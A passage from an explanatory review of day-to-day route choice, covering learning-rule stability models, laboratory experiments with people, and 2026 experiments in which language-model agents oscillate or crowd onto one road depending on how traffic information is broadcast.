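Bielawski and colleagues proved that for large enough a, almost every starting load ends up in such a cycle if b lies between (1 − σ)/(2 − σ) and 1/(2 − σ). Outside that range, large values of a lead to chaos. For b above one half, the condition for a cycle is σ > 2 − 1/b. To meet it, users must discard more than a third of their experience every round when b = 0.6, and more than two thirds when b = 0.75. If users have no memory at all, the load never becomes chaotic.

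Their simulations for b = 0.4, the mirror image of b = 0.6, fit this pattern. Chaos starts at a much higher a with σ = 0.25 than with full memory, and at σ = 0.5 nothing more complicated than a two-round cycle appears. But the theorem covers only very large a, and at intermediate values of a, four-round cycles sometimes occur within the range that is supposed to be regular.

When a forgetful population settles, it doesn't settle at the equilibrium split, because its log odds keep drifting back towards an even choice. With b = 0.7, σ = 0.5 and a = 5, for example, 64% of users end up on road A instead of 70%. When the load swings, its average can also differ from the equilibrium split, which never happens with full memory. If users forget at all, every pair of roads becomes unstable once a is high enough, whereas users with full memory can still settle if the roads are unequal enough.

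Memory can also enter through a shared belief. *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events* (Metaxas and Sapsis, 2026) models two roads, one of which occasionally suffers a severe disruption. All users share one estimate of that risk and count it against that road when choosing between the two. They adjust the estimate gradually as the road gets busier or quieter, so the load and the belief affect each other with a lag. The equilibrium can be stable while other starting points lead to cycles or chaos, and very high learning rates produce regular cycles again. Smoothing a shared signal therefore does not guarantee stability if users react strongly to it.

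### Learning only from the route taken

Users who follow multiplicative weights update see the travel times on both roads. Those who follow Q-learning, a basic reinforcement learning method, usually learn only from their own trips. Each Q-learning user stores an estimated travel time for every route and normally takes the route with the lowest estimate. After a trip, the user moves the estimate for that route part of the way towards the travel time they experienced.

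In *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning*, Carissimo, Nagler and Nax (2025) simulated 100 such learners for 100,000 rounds, with 40 runs for each setting. Their network contains a version of Braess's paradox, in which an extra road makes everyone slower. Learners choose between three routes, "up", "down" and "cross". The travel time on "cross" is 1 plus the share of users on it. The travel time on "up" is 1 plus the shares on "up" and "cross", and "down" works the same way. "Cross" is therefore never slower than the other two, and at equilibrium everyone takes it, with a travel time of 2. If half went up and half went down, each trip would take only 1.5.

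Depending on their settings, the learners either settle at the equilibrium or cycle. In a cycle, many of them suddenly leave "cross", and average travel time drops towards 1.5, then slowly climbs back to 2 as they return. Carissimo and colleagues trace the cycles to outdated estimates. The learners pick a route at random in only 1% of rounds, so one that prefers "cross" tries "up" about once in 300 rounds and relies on an old estimate in between. The cycles disappeared when the researchers let the learners update their estimates for untried routes as quickly as for the route taken.

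In this network the cycles reduce average travel time. It was lowest when learners moved their estimates 60% to 80% of the way to each new observation, which also produced the fastest cycles. Full information removed the cycles and returned everyone to the slow equilibrium. On the two-road network any departure from equilibrium wastes time, because the equilibrium is also the optimum. Whether an operator should suppress oscillation therefore depends on how close the equilibrium is to the optimum.

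The beneficial cycles are hard to sustain when different people design the learners. If everyone else uses a learning rate of 0.6, a single designer does best with a rate of about 0.01. If everyone else learns slowly, a fast learner does better. No common learning rate is an equilibrium among designers, and Carissimo and colleagues found that the mixed equilibria improve little or not at all on a cost of 2. This competition gives designers a reason to make their agents differ.

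### Diverse users

In *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025) used the two-road model to test whether a diverse population is more stable. It might be, because users who differ are less likely to move together. Their users fall into types, each with its own learning rate and initial probability of taking road A. All users apply multiplicative weights update and see the same travel times.

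A diverse population has infinitely many equilibria, because any combination of habits that puts a share b of users on road A is an equilibrium. The starting point and the learning rates determine which one the population can reach. It provably reaches that equilibrium if all types learn slowly, and an earlier version of the paper by Bielawski and colleagues gives an explicit condition, that every type's a is below 8. If the roads are unequal and all types learn fast enough, the population becomes chaotic. The average load over time still converges to b, but the average for a single type may not match its equilibrium value.

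Diversity does so little because everyone reacts to the same news. Let s be the running total of the gaps x − b since the start. After any number of rounds, the log odds of a user with learning rate aᵢ have fallen by aᵢs, so the single number s determines what every user will do. It follows the rule

s′ = s + x(s) − b

where x(s) is the average probability of taking road A across the population. However many types there are, the model is still a map of one variable. The slope of this map at equilibrium is 1 minus the population average of aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ), where xᵢ is the probability with which type i takes road A. Small disturbances die out if that average is below 2.

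The theorems do not cover a mixture of fast and slow learners, but the supplementary proofs can be extended to one. There, Bielawski and colleagues bound each type's contribution to the slope by a quarter of its learning rate, so the same argument works as long as the average learning rate is below 8, even if some individual rates are higher. For example, if 30% of users have a = 20 and the rest have a = 2, the average is 7.4 and the population converges from every starting point.

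Mixing learning rates without lowering their average affects stability much less. The main example in the 2025 paper has two equally large types on roads with b = 0.3, one learning three times as fast as the other. Their initial probabilities of taking road A are 20% and 60%. By the slope formula, this population loses stability when the two rates reach about 4.6 and 13.7, an average of 9.1, compared with 9.5 for a uniform population on the same roads. In a simulation with 999 types, learning rates ranged from 6 to 42 and initial probabilities from almost 0 to 92%, and the load was still chaotic after 20,000 rounds.

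A small group of very fast learners can destabilise the equilibrium by itself, but it cannot move more traffic than its own share. If 10% of users on equal roads have a = 200 and the rest hardly react, the load will swing only between about 45% and 55%.

Different habits help more than different learning rates. If everyone has the same learning rate and V is the variance of the users' probabilities at equilibrium, the stability limit becomes

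a < 2/(b(1 − b) − V)

When V = 0, this is the limit for identical users. If instead half the users take road A 95% of the time and the other half take it 5% of the time, the limit on equal roads rises from 8 to about 42, because users with firm habits barely respond to small differences in travel time.

A large disturbance can still destabilize such a population. At a = 30, well below its limit, the share on road A returns to 50% after a small shock. But if a disturbance pushes that share below about 37%, the swings grow until it alternates between 0.6% and 99.4%. Once enough delay has accumulated on one road, even those with firm habits switch.

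The protection also depends on users' habits staying different. Under multiplicative weights update with a common learning rate, each round changes everyone's log odds by the same amount, so the differences between users last forever. If users forget, those differences are multiplied by 1 − σ each round. With σ = 0.1 they halve about every seven rounds, and the population soon behaves like a uniform one.

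Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Regret Minimization in Population Network Games*, prove that differences between agents also vanish under another learning rule. Their agents belong to large populations at the nodes of a network and play two-player games against members of neighbouring populations. Each agent averages its regret for every action over all past rounds and favours actions with high regret. Agents in the same population receive the same feedback, so their initial differences make up a shrinking share of the average. The variance of their regrets falls in proportion to 1/t², and in one simulated coordination game it had almost disappeared by round 14.

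The agents in Hu and colleagues' model converge in a broad class of games with a potential function, to a state in which better actions are more likely but not certain. Averaging over all past rounds gives round t a weight of only 1/t, so the agents react less and less to new information. This is why they can converge despite the chaos in the other 2025 paper, even though agents who become identical ought to be easier to destabilise. For two equal roads, the stability condition for averaging becomes k < 4(2t − 1), which holds from some round onwards for any fixed k; a population with k = 400, for example, would become stable from round 51.

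The proof by Hu and colleagues also uses continuous time, which rules out the overshooting that a population can produce within a single round. Their agents settle because they give new information less weight over time. They would lose that advantage if a designer kept the weight constant so that they could follow changing conditions.

| Condition | Effect on stability | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| A random fraction p reconsiders each round | Multiplies the limit on a by 1/p | Fails if all users reconsider on the same day |
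| Users average past costs, with weight w on the latest | On equal roads, the limit on k rises from 4 to 4(2/w − 1) | Users respond slowly to real changes |
| Many users act on the same old report | Causes or enlarges swings | Cautious switching restores convergence if T ≤ 1/(4Dvs) |
| A stronger penalty on near-certain choices | Raises the limit, for example from 8 to 16 on equal roads | High demand still causes alternation or chaos |
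| The learning rate shrinks over time | Eventually restores stability | Fails if demand grows too fast |
| Users imitate others | Similar limit to multiplicative weights update | Can be chaotic even on nearly equal roads |
| Users forget a fraction σ each round | On equal roads, lowers the limit from 8 to 4(2 − σ) | Can replace chaos with a two-round cycle, but shifts the resting point |
| Q-learners also update untried routes | Removes the cycles in the Braess network | Returns users to a slower equilibrium |
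| Learning rates differ | Convergence if the average a is below 8 | Chaos on unequal roads if all types learn fast |
| Habits differ, with variance V | Raises the limit to 2/(b(1 − b) − V) | Large shocks can still start swings, and forgetting removes the differences |
| Agents average regret over all past rounds | Convergence in games with a potential | Proved for continuous time, with reactions that fade |

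## Experiments with people choosing routes repeatedly

In the models above, users switch together when they respond strongly to the same information. Researchers have tested groups of people in nearly the same games since at least 1992, when Yasunori Iida and colleagues had volunteers choose repeatedly between parallel routes. Average loads came close to equilibrium, but the load in any single round could be far from it. Later experiments mostly found the same, and they measured the fluctuations and individual choices well enough to suggest why people do not switch back and forth together.

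### Two hundred rounds on two roads

Selten, Chmura and colleagues (2007), in *Commuters route choice behaviour*, ran twelve sessions, each with 18 people, mostly law and economics students in Bonn. The participants chose between a main road and a side road 200 times. A trip took 6 + 2n units of time on the main road and 12 + 3n on the side road, where n is the number of people on that road. The participants did not know these formulas, only that the main road was faster if both roads carried the same number of people. At equilibrium, 12 people take the main road, 6 take the side road, and every trip takes 30 units. In six sessions, people learned only their own travel time after each round, and in the other six they also learned the time on the other road.

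The average number of people on the side road was 5.98 with the limited feedback and 6.06 with the fuller feedback. But the number kept changing from round to round until the end of every session, with a standard deviation between 1.53 and 1.94. The standard deviation would have been 2 if each of the 18 people had taken the side road at random one time in three, and 9 if they had all alternated between the roads together. The numbers therefore varied a little less than they would have under independent random choice, and far less than under joint alternation.

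Four or five of the 18 people changed roads in a typical round. In every session, those who changed more often tended to earn less.

Selten and colleagues also looked at what prompted a change. A direct responder tends to leave a road after a slow trip. A contrary responder (often called a contrarian) tends to leave after a fast one, perhaps expecting the good result to attract a crowd. To classify people, they counted each person's changes (c) and stays (s) after trips slower (−) or faster (+) than at equilibrium, and computed

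Q = (c₋s₊ − c₊s₋) / (c₋s₊ + c₊s₋)

Direct responders were those with a Q above 0.5, and contrary responders were those with a Q below −0.5. By these definitions, 44% were direct, 14% were contrary and 42% fell in between. Even a fairly weak tendency can qualify for a label. For example, someone who changes roads after 40 of 100 slow trips and 10 of 100 fast ones has a Q of 0.71 and counts as direct, despite staying on the same road after most slow trips.

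Contrary responders steady the traffic by partly offsetting the moves of direct responders. When the main road is slow, direct responders switch to the side road while contrary responders switch to the main road.

These may not be fixed types of people. Selten and colleagues simulated 18 identical learners who could take either road or follow the direct or contrary rule. The learners increasingly chose whichever option had worked well for them. Because chance gave them different histories, they came to favour different rules, and their Q values had a similar spread to those of the real groups. The researchers chose the learners' starting values to fit the data, so the simulation shows only that such differences can arise among identical learners.

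### The Braess network

*Choice of routes in congested traffic networks* (Rapoport, Kugler and colleagues, 2009) tested Braess's paradox, which also appeared in the Q-learning simulations of Carissimo and colleagues. In the first experiment, groups of 18 played 40 rounds on a network with two routes, each costing 210 plus 10 per user, and 40 rounds on the same network with a free link added between the routes. Some groups played with the link first. Without the link, players split evenly at equilibrium and each has a cost of 300. The link creates a third route, made up of the halves of the other two whose cost rises with use. This route is always the cheapest, so at equilibrium all 18 players take it and each has a cost of 360.

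Without the link, the average split was 9.02 to 8.98, according to figures that Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) reproduce in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* for comparison with language models. With the link, an average of 14.82 people took the new route and the other three or so divided between the old ones. Gisches and Rapoport (2012) report in *Degrading network capacity may improve performance* that traffic in the earlier experiment kept varying, and that the variation shrank only very slowly. The order of the two networks made no difference.

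A crowd can hardly overshoot on the network with the link, because the new route remains the best choice however many people take it. This may explain why, in an experiment described in the review *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information* (2020), people reached the equilibrium of the original network only on average, but fluctuated less with the link in place. Convergence in the Braess network is therefore weak evidence that people would settle into a stable split between two ordinary roads, where the better choice depends on what everyone else does.

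### Forty days with four decisions each

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI and human decision-making mechanisms in daily collaborative experiments*, had five groups of 15 students choose routes for 160 rounds, split into 40 simulated days with four decisions each. Nine students in each group chose between one local road and an expressway, and the other six chose between a second local road and the same expressway. Travel times rose with the fourth power of the load, which in theory makes swings more likely and the delays they cause longer. At equilibrium, seven people use the expressway and each trip takes about 16 minutes. If all 15 used it, a trip would take about 240 minutes.

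The groups stayed close to equilibrium, with slightly too few people on the expressway. Total travel time averaged 270 per round, about 13% more than at equilibrium. The published loads average each day's four decisions, which would hide alternation from one decision to the next. But people changed roads only about 0.8 times a day on average, and people in a group that alternated would have changed about four times.

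People also became more settled. At the start, Wang and colleagues classified 40% of them as "status quo" players, who mostly kept to their road. By the end, that share was 64%. The share of "naive" players, who resemble Selten's direct responders, fell from 23% to 12%, and the share who switched often regardless of traffic fell from 20% to 5%. The share of "strategic" players, who resemble the contrary responders, changed little, from 17% to about 19%.

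### Why people do not swing together

*Investigating day-to-day route choices based on multi-scenario laboratory experiments. Part I* (Qi, Jia and colleagues, 2023) provides the best data on this question. The researchers recruited 312 students in Tianjin to play eight versions of the game, most of which lasted 75 to 110 rounds. After each round, the students saw the travel times on all routes. The five versions with two roads used groups of 16 people.

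On two identical roads, about 30% of people switched after a round in which their road had been 8 units faster than the other, and about 41% switched when it had been 8 units slower. In the ten-user example, these figures would be 0% and 100%. People's choices thus depended only weakly on the last round's difference in travel times. The slope calculation used for the learning rules can show how far this weak dependence kept them from instability.

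Qi and colleagues fitted curves that relate the chance of switching to the difference in travel time. For each pair of roads, these curves imply a slope at equilibrium. Swings would grow only if this slope were below −1. The curves also imply how much the load would vary if people switched independently with the fitted probabilities.

| Travel times with f users | Equilibrium split | Mean load on first road | Slope | Standard deviation from independent switching | Observed standard deviation |
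|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + 2f and 6 + 2f | 8:8 | 8.04 | −0.11 | 1.88 | 1.77 |
| 10 + 4f and 24 + 6f | 11:5 | 10.90 | −0.10 | 1.65 | 1.52 |
| 5 + 2f and 12 + 3f | 11:5 | 10.92 | −0.07 | 1.71 | 1.71 |
| 12 + 4f and 24 + 6f | 10.8:5.2 | 10.59 | −0.05 | 1.80 | 1.88 |
| 6 + 2f and 12 + 3f | 10.8:5.2 | 10.61 | 0.01 | 1.78 | 1.95 |

All five slopes are close to zero, so an excess of traffic on one day has almost disappeared by the next, apart from new random variation. The observed fluctuations are about the size that independent switching would produce, so overshooting is not needed to explain them. Their effect was also small. On the identical roads they raised the average trip from 22 to about 22.8, whereas every trip would have been 38 for a group that alternated.

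Inertia explains part of this stability. In the simplest model that Qi and colleagues fitted to the identical roads, about 65% of people reconsider their choice in any round, and each extra unit of delay on a road lowers their log odds of choosing it by 0.044. With 16 people, this gives k ≈ 2.8 in the notation used earlier for users who average past delays. The stability limit for k is 4 if everyone reconsiders every round and about 8.4 if 65% do. Inertia therefore roughly doubles the limit, but the group would have settled without it because those who reconsidered also responded weakly to delay.

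Differences between people's habits seem to matter less. *Aligning LLM agents with human learning and adjustment behavior* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which tuned language-model agents to one of Wang's groups, lists how often each person took each road. One person took the local road 95% of the time in the first half and 99% in the second, while another went from 90% to 40%. Among the nine people who shared a starting point, the spread of these habits would raise the stability limit for multiplicative weights update by only about a fifth. This figure is rough because the formula for the limit assumes two separate roads and a learning rule that people may not follow.

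The experiments do not show why the average response is weak. Everyone may respond weakly, or strong direct and contrary responses may cancel out, as Selten's results suggest they partly do. The experiments also do not show why people keep the same route. Qi and colleagues suggest that people may be indifferent to small savings, fear regret, be lazy, or expect others to leave and clear the road. How people would respond to larger savings, or to knowing more about each other's plans, depends on which explanation is right.

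### More information

In Selten's experiment, showing people the travel times on both roads instead of only their own made play slightly steadier. The standard deviation fell from 1.78 to 1.67 people, and the number of road changes per round fell from 4.8 to 4.3. People who saw only their own travel time had to try the other road now and then to learn its travel time. The effect was small compared with the differences between groups, and the least steady of the twelve sessions was one in which people saw both times.

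Gisches and Rapoport varied players' information more widely. They had ten groups of 18 people play 60 rounds on a six-route network and 60 on a four-route network. After each round, five groups saw everyone's routes and costs, while members of the other five saw only the traffic and cost on their own route. Average choices converged to equilibrium in both conditions.

So telling people about past traffic did not make them swing between routes, even when they all saw the same figures. That fits their weak response, since shared information synchronizes only the people who act on it. These experiments did not tell people what others were likely to do next, but Ezaki and colleagues did in 2026, with all-human and mixed groups. More information can also make trips slower. *An experimental study of the Online Information Paradox* tested a network where theory predicts that live information during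 the trip raises total travel cost, and found that it did with real players.

### Small groups and small stakes

A larger population might be less stable than these groups. If people kept responding to each unit of delay as they did on Qi's identical roads, and the roads stayed the same, about 48 people would be enough to make the equilibrium unstable. The laboratory results would then depend as much on group size as on the nature of the players.

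However, people's response to each unit of delay does not seem to be fixed. In two of Qi's comparisons, the experimenters doubled every travel time without changing the equilibrium split. Under multiplicative weights update with a fixed learning rate, this would double *a*. But the fitted response per unit of delay fell by 9% to 59% across the four switching directions, and the fluctuations became slightly smaller. People apparently judged delays partly in proportion to the length of the trip. This weakens the argument of Piliouras and colleagues that users react to the delays they actually experience, at least for people and for a doubling. It is unknown whether people would adjust enough to offset a hundredfold increase in traffic.

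If people keep the slope near zero in larger populations, random fluctuations shrink relative to the size of the group. A standard deviation of 1.77 among 16 people is 11% of the group. Among 1,600 people who switched independently at the same rates, it would be about 1%. Swings caused by overshooting do not average out as the group grows.

The low stakes may explain some of the weak response. In Selten's experiment, saving one unit of travel time earned 0.015 German marks, less than one euro cent. In Qi's, it earned about 0.3 US cents. Players also did not actually have to wait through delays, and rounds followed one another within a minute. In one experiment described in the 2020 review, however, people chose a route once a day in the app WeChat, on the Braess network with the extra link, and they too reached the equilibrium.

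Real commuters may switch routes even less often than laboratory players. *Routing Games in the Wild* (2017), a study of students travelling in Singapore, found that about 94% of those who used the same mode of transport every day also took the same route. But real networks offer many more routes, and *Day-to-day route choice in networks with different sets for choice* (2021) found that people switch more when they have more routes to choose from.

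## Experiments with language-model agents on two roads

People's weak responses and varied habits help keep groups near the equilibrium split, but agents that all run on the same language model may lack them. The two-road experiment that Ezaki and colleagues published in September 2026 is the closest test of this so far, because agents, people and mixed groups all played the same game.

### The game and its four broadcasts

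If n of N commuters take a road, a trip on it lasts 20 + 80n/N minutes. Every trip takes 60 minutes at an even split and 100 if everyone takes the same road. Travel time depends only on the share of commuters on a road, so in theory population size should not matter. Groups of 20 agents behaved almost exactly like groups of 50.

In the main experiment, 50 agents running on GPT-5.4 mini played 60 rounds. A program assigned roads at random in round 1, and the agents chose from round 2 onwards. In every prompt, the agent was told that all the other drivers faced the same choice with similar information. It was instructed to consider how they might react, then return a road and a one-sentence reason.

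The researchers compared four versions of the daily traffic broadcast, with ten runs of each. The first gave no report. The second gave the previous day's travel times on both roads. The third gave a tip naming the road that had been less crowded. The fourth added a warning to the tip that many drivers were expected to see the same information and switch, so the named road might become congested.

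| Broadcast | Imbalance | Agents switching each round | Average trip (minutes) | Share choosing the previously emptier road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 99% | 96 | 0.96 |
| Numbers | 0.23 | 66% | 71 | 0.69 |
| Tip | 0.13 | 71% | 64 | 0.54 |
| Tip and warning | 0.47 | 7% | 95 | 0.04 |
| Independent coin flips, for comparison | 0.06 | 50% | 61 | 0.50 |

Imbalance is the average distance between a road's share of traffic and one half, so it ranges from 0 to 0.5. The agents' figures cover rounds 6 to 60 and are medians of the ten runs, except for the last column, which gives means.

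Without a report, the agents knew only their own past trips, but they still synchronized. In the run where the split went from 29:21 to 2:48, all 29 agents on the slower road switched and 19 of the other 21 stayed. From then on, the crowd moved back and forth between the roads.

With the warning, the crowd stayed on the same road. At a split of 47:3, an agent on the busy road travels for 95 minutes and could cut this to 26 by switching alone, so the split is far from an equilibrium. The researchers continued all ten runs to round 100, and the crowding persisted in every run. In the run whose stated reasons they analysed, 89% of the reasons mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road. Stated reasons do not reliably show how a model reached its choice, but these fit the simplest explanation, which is that each agent avoided the emptier road because it expected the others to go there.

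### Alternation and concentration from one rule

Ezaki and colleagues give a formula for the cost of these patterns but do not derive the patterns themselves. A very simple rule is enough to produce both. Suppose that a constant share f of the population always chooses the road that was emptier in the previous round, and let x be the share on road A. The response function is then

x′ = f if x < ½, and x′ = 1 − f if x > ½

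If f is above ½, the emptier road becomes the busier one in the next round, so the load on each road alternates between f and 1 − f. If f is below ½, the emptier road stays emptier and the loads don't change. The split is even only when f = ½.

In this game, the average trip takes 60 + 160(x − ½)² minutes. This average is therefore the same for f and 1 − f, even though the load alternates in one case and stays constant in the other. It is 93.9 minutes for both f = 0.96 and f = 0.04. The ten runs without a report averaged 94.2 minutes, and the ten with the warning averaged 94.3. The figures of 96 and 95 in the table are medians. In both conditions, f hardly varied from round to round.

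The rule fits the other two broadcasts less well. With numbers or the bare tip, f varied several times more than it would if agents chose independently with fixed probabilities. The researchers calculate that this variation accounts for about 5 of the 11 extra minutes with numbers and nearly all of the extra time with the tip.

The last load alone does not determine f either, because the agents' reaction to a report also depended on their own recent trips. In five runs, the researchers replaced the warning with numbers from round 31. At first, 96% to 100% of agents chose the road that had been nearly empty, which jammed it. The next day's report showed an equally extreme difference, but at most about three quarters of agents chose the emptier road. By then, most agents had been stuck on both roads within two days.

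### How this differs from the learning model

Under multiplicative weights update, users react less to small differences in travel time than to large ones, and swings between equal roads grow only when a exceeds the stability limit of 8. With this game's travel times, a population would reach that limit if each minute of difference changed the odds of choosing a road by about 5%. The constant-share rule has no such limit, because any f other than one half keeps the load away from an even split, however small the last difference was.

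The alternation without a report does not show which description is right, because a population of learners above the limit also ends up alternating between two fixed loads, and a ≈ 14 would give the same 96:4 split. Persistent concentration does not fit the learner description. Learners move towards the road that has been faster, whatever their learning rate, but these agents started from a nearly even split and moved away from it.

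Having fewer agents reconsider each day would reduce the alternation but would not prevent crowding onto one road. If a random tenth of the agents reconsidered each day, still following the constant-share rule, the load would swing only between about 52:48 and 48:52 with f = 0.96. With f = 0.04, the population would still end up at 96:4, but more slowly.

### Reacting to congestion or simply alternating

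Some language models alternate even when there is no congestion to avoid. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had four small open models play repeated two-player games. Two of them, Qwen 2.5 7B and Granite 3.3 8B, changed their action in more than 90% of rounds when they could not exchange messages, even in games where one action was always better. The 99% switching rate on the two roads could therefore be partly due to this tendency to alternate.

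The results with the bare tip support this suspicion. An agent that chooses at random without memory changes its action at most half the time, as Lorè and colleagues point out. With the tip, 71% of the agents changed roads each round, although the roads were close to balanced. The published averages imply that about 69% of the agents on the busier road left it and about 74% of those on the emptier road left it, so their switching had little to do with which road had been crowded.

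A habit of changing roads every day cannot by itself explain the large swings. If all 50 agents had done this from the start, the initial random split would have swapped sides each day, and the average trip would have taken about 61 minutes. The agents must first have gathered on one road by reacting to congestion, as when 29 agents left the slow road and 19 stayed on the fast one. Once nearly all of them move together, habit and reaction lead to the same choices.

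In one run without a report, about four agents were always on the opposite road from the other 46 and travelled for about 27 minutes a day. Even these agents changed roads every morning, which was the right choice because the crowd was about to move to the road they had just used. The researchers did not run a control in which crowding had no effect on travel time, which would have helped show whether agents switched out of habit or in reaction to congestion.

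### A simple learner for comparison

The researchers also simulated a population of logit learners. Each learner estimates the travel time on each road and is more likely to take the one with the lower estimate. Each extra minute of estimated time lowers the log odds of choosing a road by about 0.1. After a trip, the learner moves its estimate for the road it took 30% of the way to the observed time. If there is a report, it then moves both estimates halfway to the reported times.

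A slope calculation shows what the reports should do. Let w be the average weight that the estimates give to the latest day's travel times. Near an even split, the load's gap from one half is multiplied each round by

1 − 5w

Without reports, half the learners try each road, so w is 0.15 and the factor is 0.25, and small gaps die out. With reports, w is 0.575 and the factor is about −1.9, so the swings grow. This growth starts once w exceeds 0.4.

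In the simulations, reports of travel times raised the standard learners' imbalance from 0.06 to 0.44 and their average trip from 61 to 91 minutes. The same reports lowered imbalance among the GPT-5.4 mini agents from 0.48 to 0.23. Ezaki and colleagues had specified a test of this contrast in advance, and the contrast held in all ten pairs of runs. Someone who used the standard learner to decide whether to publish travel times would have made the wrong choice for these agents.

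This contrast depends on the learner's settings and on the model. Learners half as sensitive to travel time would have stayed stable with reports. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash moved in the same direction as the learners. In a small test with two runs for each combination of model and broadcast, broadcasting numbers raised their average imbalance from 0.25 to 0.36 and their average trip from 73 to 83 minutes.

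### Changing the message

Adding the previous day's travel times to the tip made things worse. It raised f from 0.54 to 0.82, all five populations oscillated, and the average trip took 80 minutes. Adding them to the warning shortened the average trip slightly, from 95 to 86 minutes. The agents could now see how much faster the other road had been, but only 13% took it.

Small changes in wording also affected the results. One paraphrase of the warning made no difference, but another lowered the average trip to 83 minutes and raised switching from 7% to 25%. A more emphatic warning put nearly all the agents on one road. Two paraphrases of the numerical report, with the same figures, gave average trips of 75 and 79 minutes instead of 71.

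*How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026), by the same team, tested this dependence more systematically. It varied the description of the group's state while keeping the model, the rules of motion and the starting point fixed. Agents responded differently to the same state when it was described differently, even when both descriptions were histograms containing the same information. A measured f may therefore not hold after the prompt is edited.

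The agents' latest instructions quickly overrode their past behavior. When the researchers replaced numbers with the warning in round 31, no agent in any of the five runs took the advertised road that day. An operator could therefore break up a persistent concentration of agents on one road by changing the message, but could also create one from one day to the next.

### Other models and more reasoning

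The warning also pushed other models away from the emptier road. The table gives averages over five runs for each broadcast. "Reasoning" is a setting that lets a model work through a problem before it answers.

| Model | Average trip, tip | Average trip, warning | f, tip | f, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, no reasoning | 65 | 94 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, low reasoning | 67 | 70 | 0.69 | 0.26 |
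| GPT-5.4 mini, medium reasoning | 62 | 75 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85 | 88 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78 | 83 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | 68 | 78 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| GPT-6 Luna, medium reasoning | 92 | 90 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The researchers called a run "frozen" if imbalance was at least 0.25, at most 20% of agents switched per round, and one road kept the majority for at least ten rounds. No Claude or Gemini run met all three conditions. But three of the five Claude runs with the warning failed only the switching condition, with 20.5% to 20.9% of agents switching per round. Trips in those three runs were almost as slow as in the frozen runs, so the label makes the models look more different than they were.

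The warning added only a few minutes for Claude and Gemini, partly because these models already avoided the emptier road when they saw the tip alone. The warning also made their choices steadier from round to round, which offset some of the time they lost by avoiding that road even more.

Reasoning helped GPT-5.4 mini, and no population froze at either reasoning setting, but the warning still slowed traffic in all ten pairs of runs. With low reasoning and the bare tip, f was 0.69 and the load alternated from round to round, as the constant-share rule predicts.

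GPT-6 Luna did worse with reasoning. At medium, its default reasoning setting, it froze in all ten runs, with or without the warning. In the run whose reasons the researchers analysed, 88% of Luna's reasons under the bare tip mentioned other drivers switching or crowding, compared with 61% for GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning, so Luna apparently worked out the warning's content on its own. An agent that thinks one step ahead expects the crowd to follow the tip and avoids that road. An agent that thinks one step further expects the others to avoid it too and takes it, but the road will be empty only if the other agents have not taken the same step.

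These are all fairly cheap models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4 mini and nano* presents GPT-5.4 mini as a small model for high-volume work. At the September 2026 launch prices reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026), Luna cost a twentieth as much per token as the larger GPT-6 Sol. The results are relevant because cheap models are plausible choices for a service that makes millions of routine decisions, but the results may not hold for stronger models. Greater model size alone is unlikely to solve the problem, though, because Ezaki and colleagues later saw larger reasoning models crowd onto one option in their server experiments.

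### Warning only some of the agents

With numbers, about 70% of agents chose the previously emptier road. With the warning, about 4% did. A mixture of the two groups should therefore be able to balance traffic. If each group kept its own f, the combined share would be one half when

0.695(1 − q) + 0.038q = 0.5

where q is the fraction of agents that receive the warning. The solution is about 30%.

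Ezaki and colleagues tested seven mixtures of agents in groups of 50. The average trip was shortest, at 63.5 minutes, when 12 of the 50 agents (24%) were warned. It was 71 minutes when everyone was given numbers and 95 minutes when everyone was warned. The warned agents partly offset the moves of the others, as contrary responders did in Selten's experiment.

The mixture was less steady than calculated. With 12 of the 50 agents warned, imbalance was 0.13, while independent choices with the same average would have given 0.06. The method also requires an operator who can send different messages to different agents and knows how each group will respond. With 38 agents warned, the average trip was back up to 78 minutes. Since a new model version or a reworded message can change f, the operator would have to measure the best fraction again after each update.

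### People in the same game

For the human comparison, the researchers recruited 240 people through the online platform Prolific. They played 40 rounds in twelve groups of 20. Six groups saw the numbers, and the other six saw the tip and warning. Each participant received £4.50 and a bonus of up to £2 that grew as their own trips got shorter.

All twelve groups stayed near balance. The average trip took 62.0 minutes with numbers and 61.8 with the warning, about the same as if everyone had chosen a road by flipping a coin. In GPT-5.4 mini populations of the same size, the average trip took 73 and 96 minutes, respectively.

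On average, 51% of people chose the previously emptier road under either broadcast, but individuals differed widely. Some nearly always followed the information and others nearly always went against it. These tendencies were stable, with a correlation of 0.73 to 0.81 between the first and second halves of a session. The agents differed about as much as identical agents would by chance, and their correlation between halves was only 0.14 to 0.23.

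People's last trip had little influence on their next choice. With the warning, they switched roads 47% of the time after a slow trip and 43% after a fast one. The agents switched 3% of the time after a slow trip and 100% after a fast one, so an agent that happened to take the empty road and had a fast trip went back to the jammed road the next morning.

### People and agents on the same roads

The researchers then formed groups of 20 that included 5, 10 or 15 GPT-5.4 mini agents, with people as the remaining players. There were eight groups for each number of agents. Everyone saw the tip and warning. The participants knew that some players were AI-controlled but not how many.

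| Agents in a group of 20 | Average trip, everyone | People | Agents | People choosing the previously emptier road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61 | 61 | 61 | 65% |
| 10 | 62 | 57 | 67 | 83% |
| 15 | 71 | 44 | 80 | 91% |

The agents behaved as before and almost never took the previously emptier road, while people took it increasingly often. In groups with 15 agents, the share of people on that road rose from 62% in the first few rounds to 95% in the last ten. They did not need to know much about the agents to do this. When asked afterwards, participants estimated on average that 63% to 69% of players were AI, whether the true proportion was 25%, 50% or 75%.

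People could almost fully make up for the agents' behavior when there were five or ten agents, but not when there were 15. If all 15 agents take one road, the five people do best by taking the other, and trips last 80 minutes for the agents and 40 for the people. The observed averages were close to this, at 80 and 44 minutes. Any one agent could have cut its trip from 80 to 44 minutes by joining the people.

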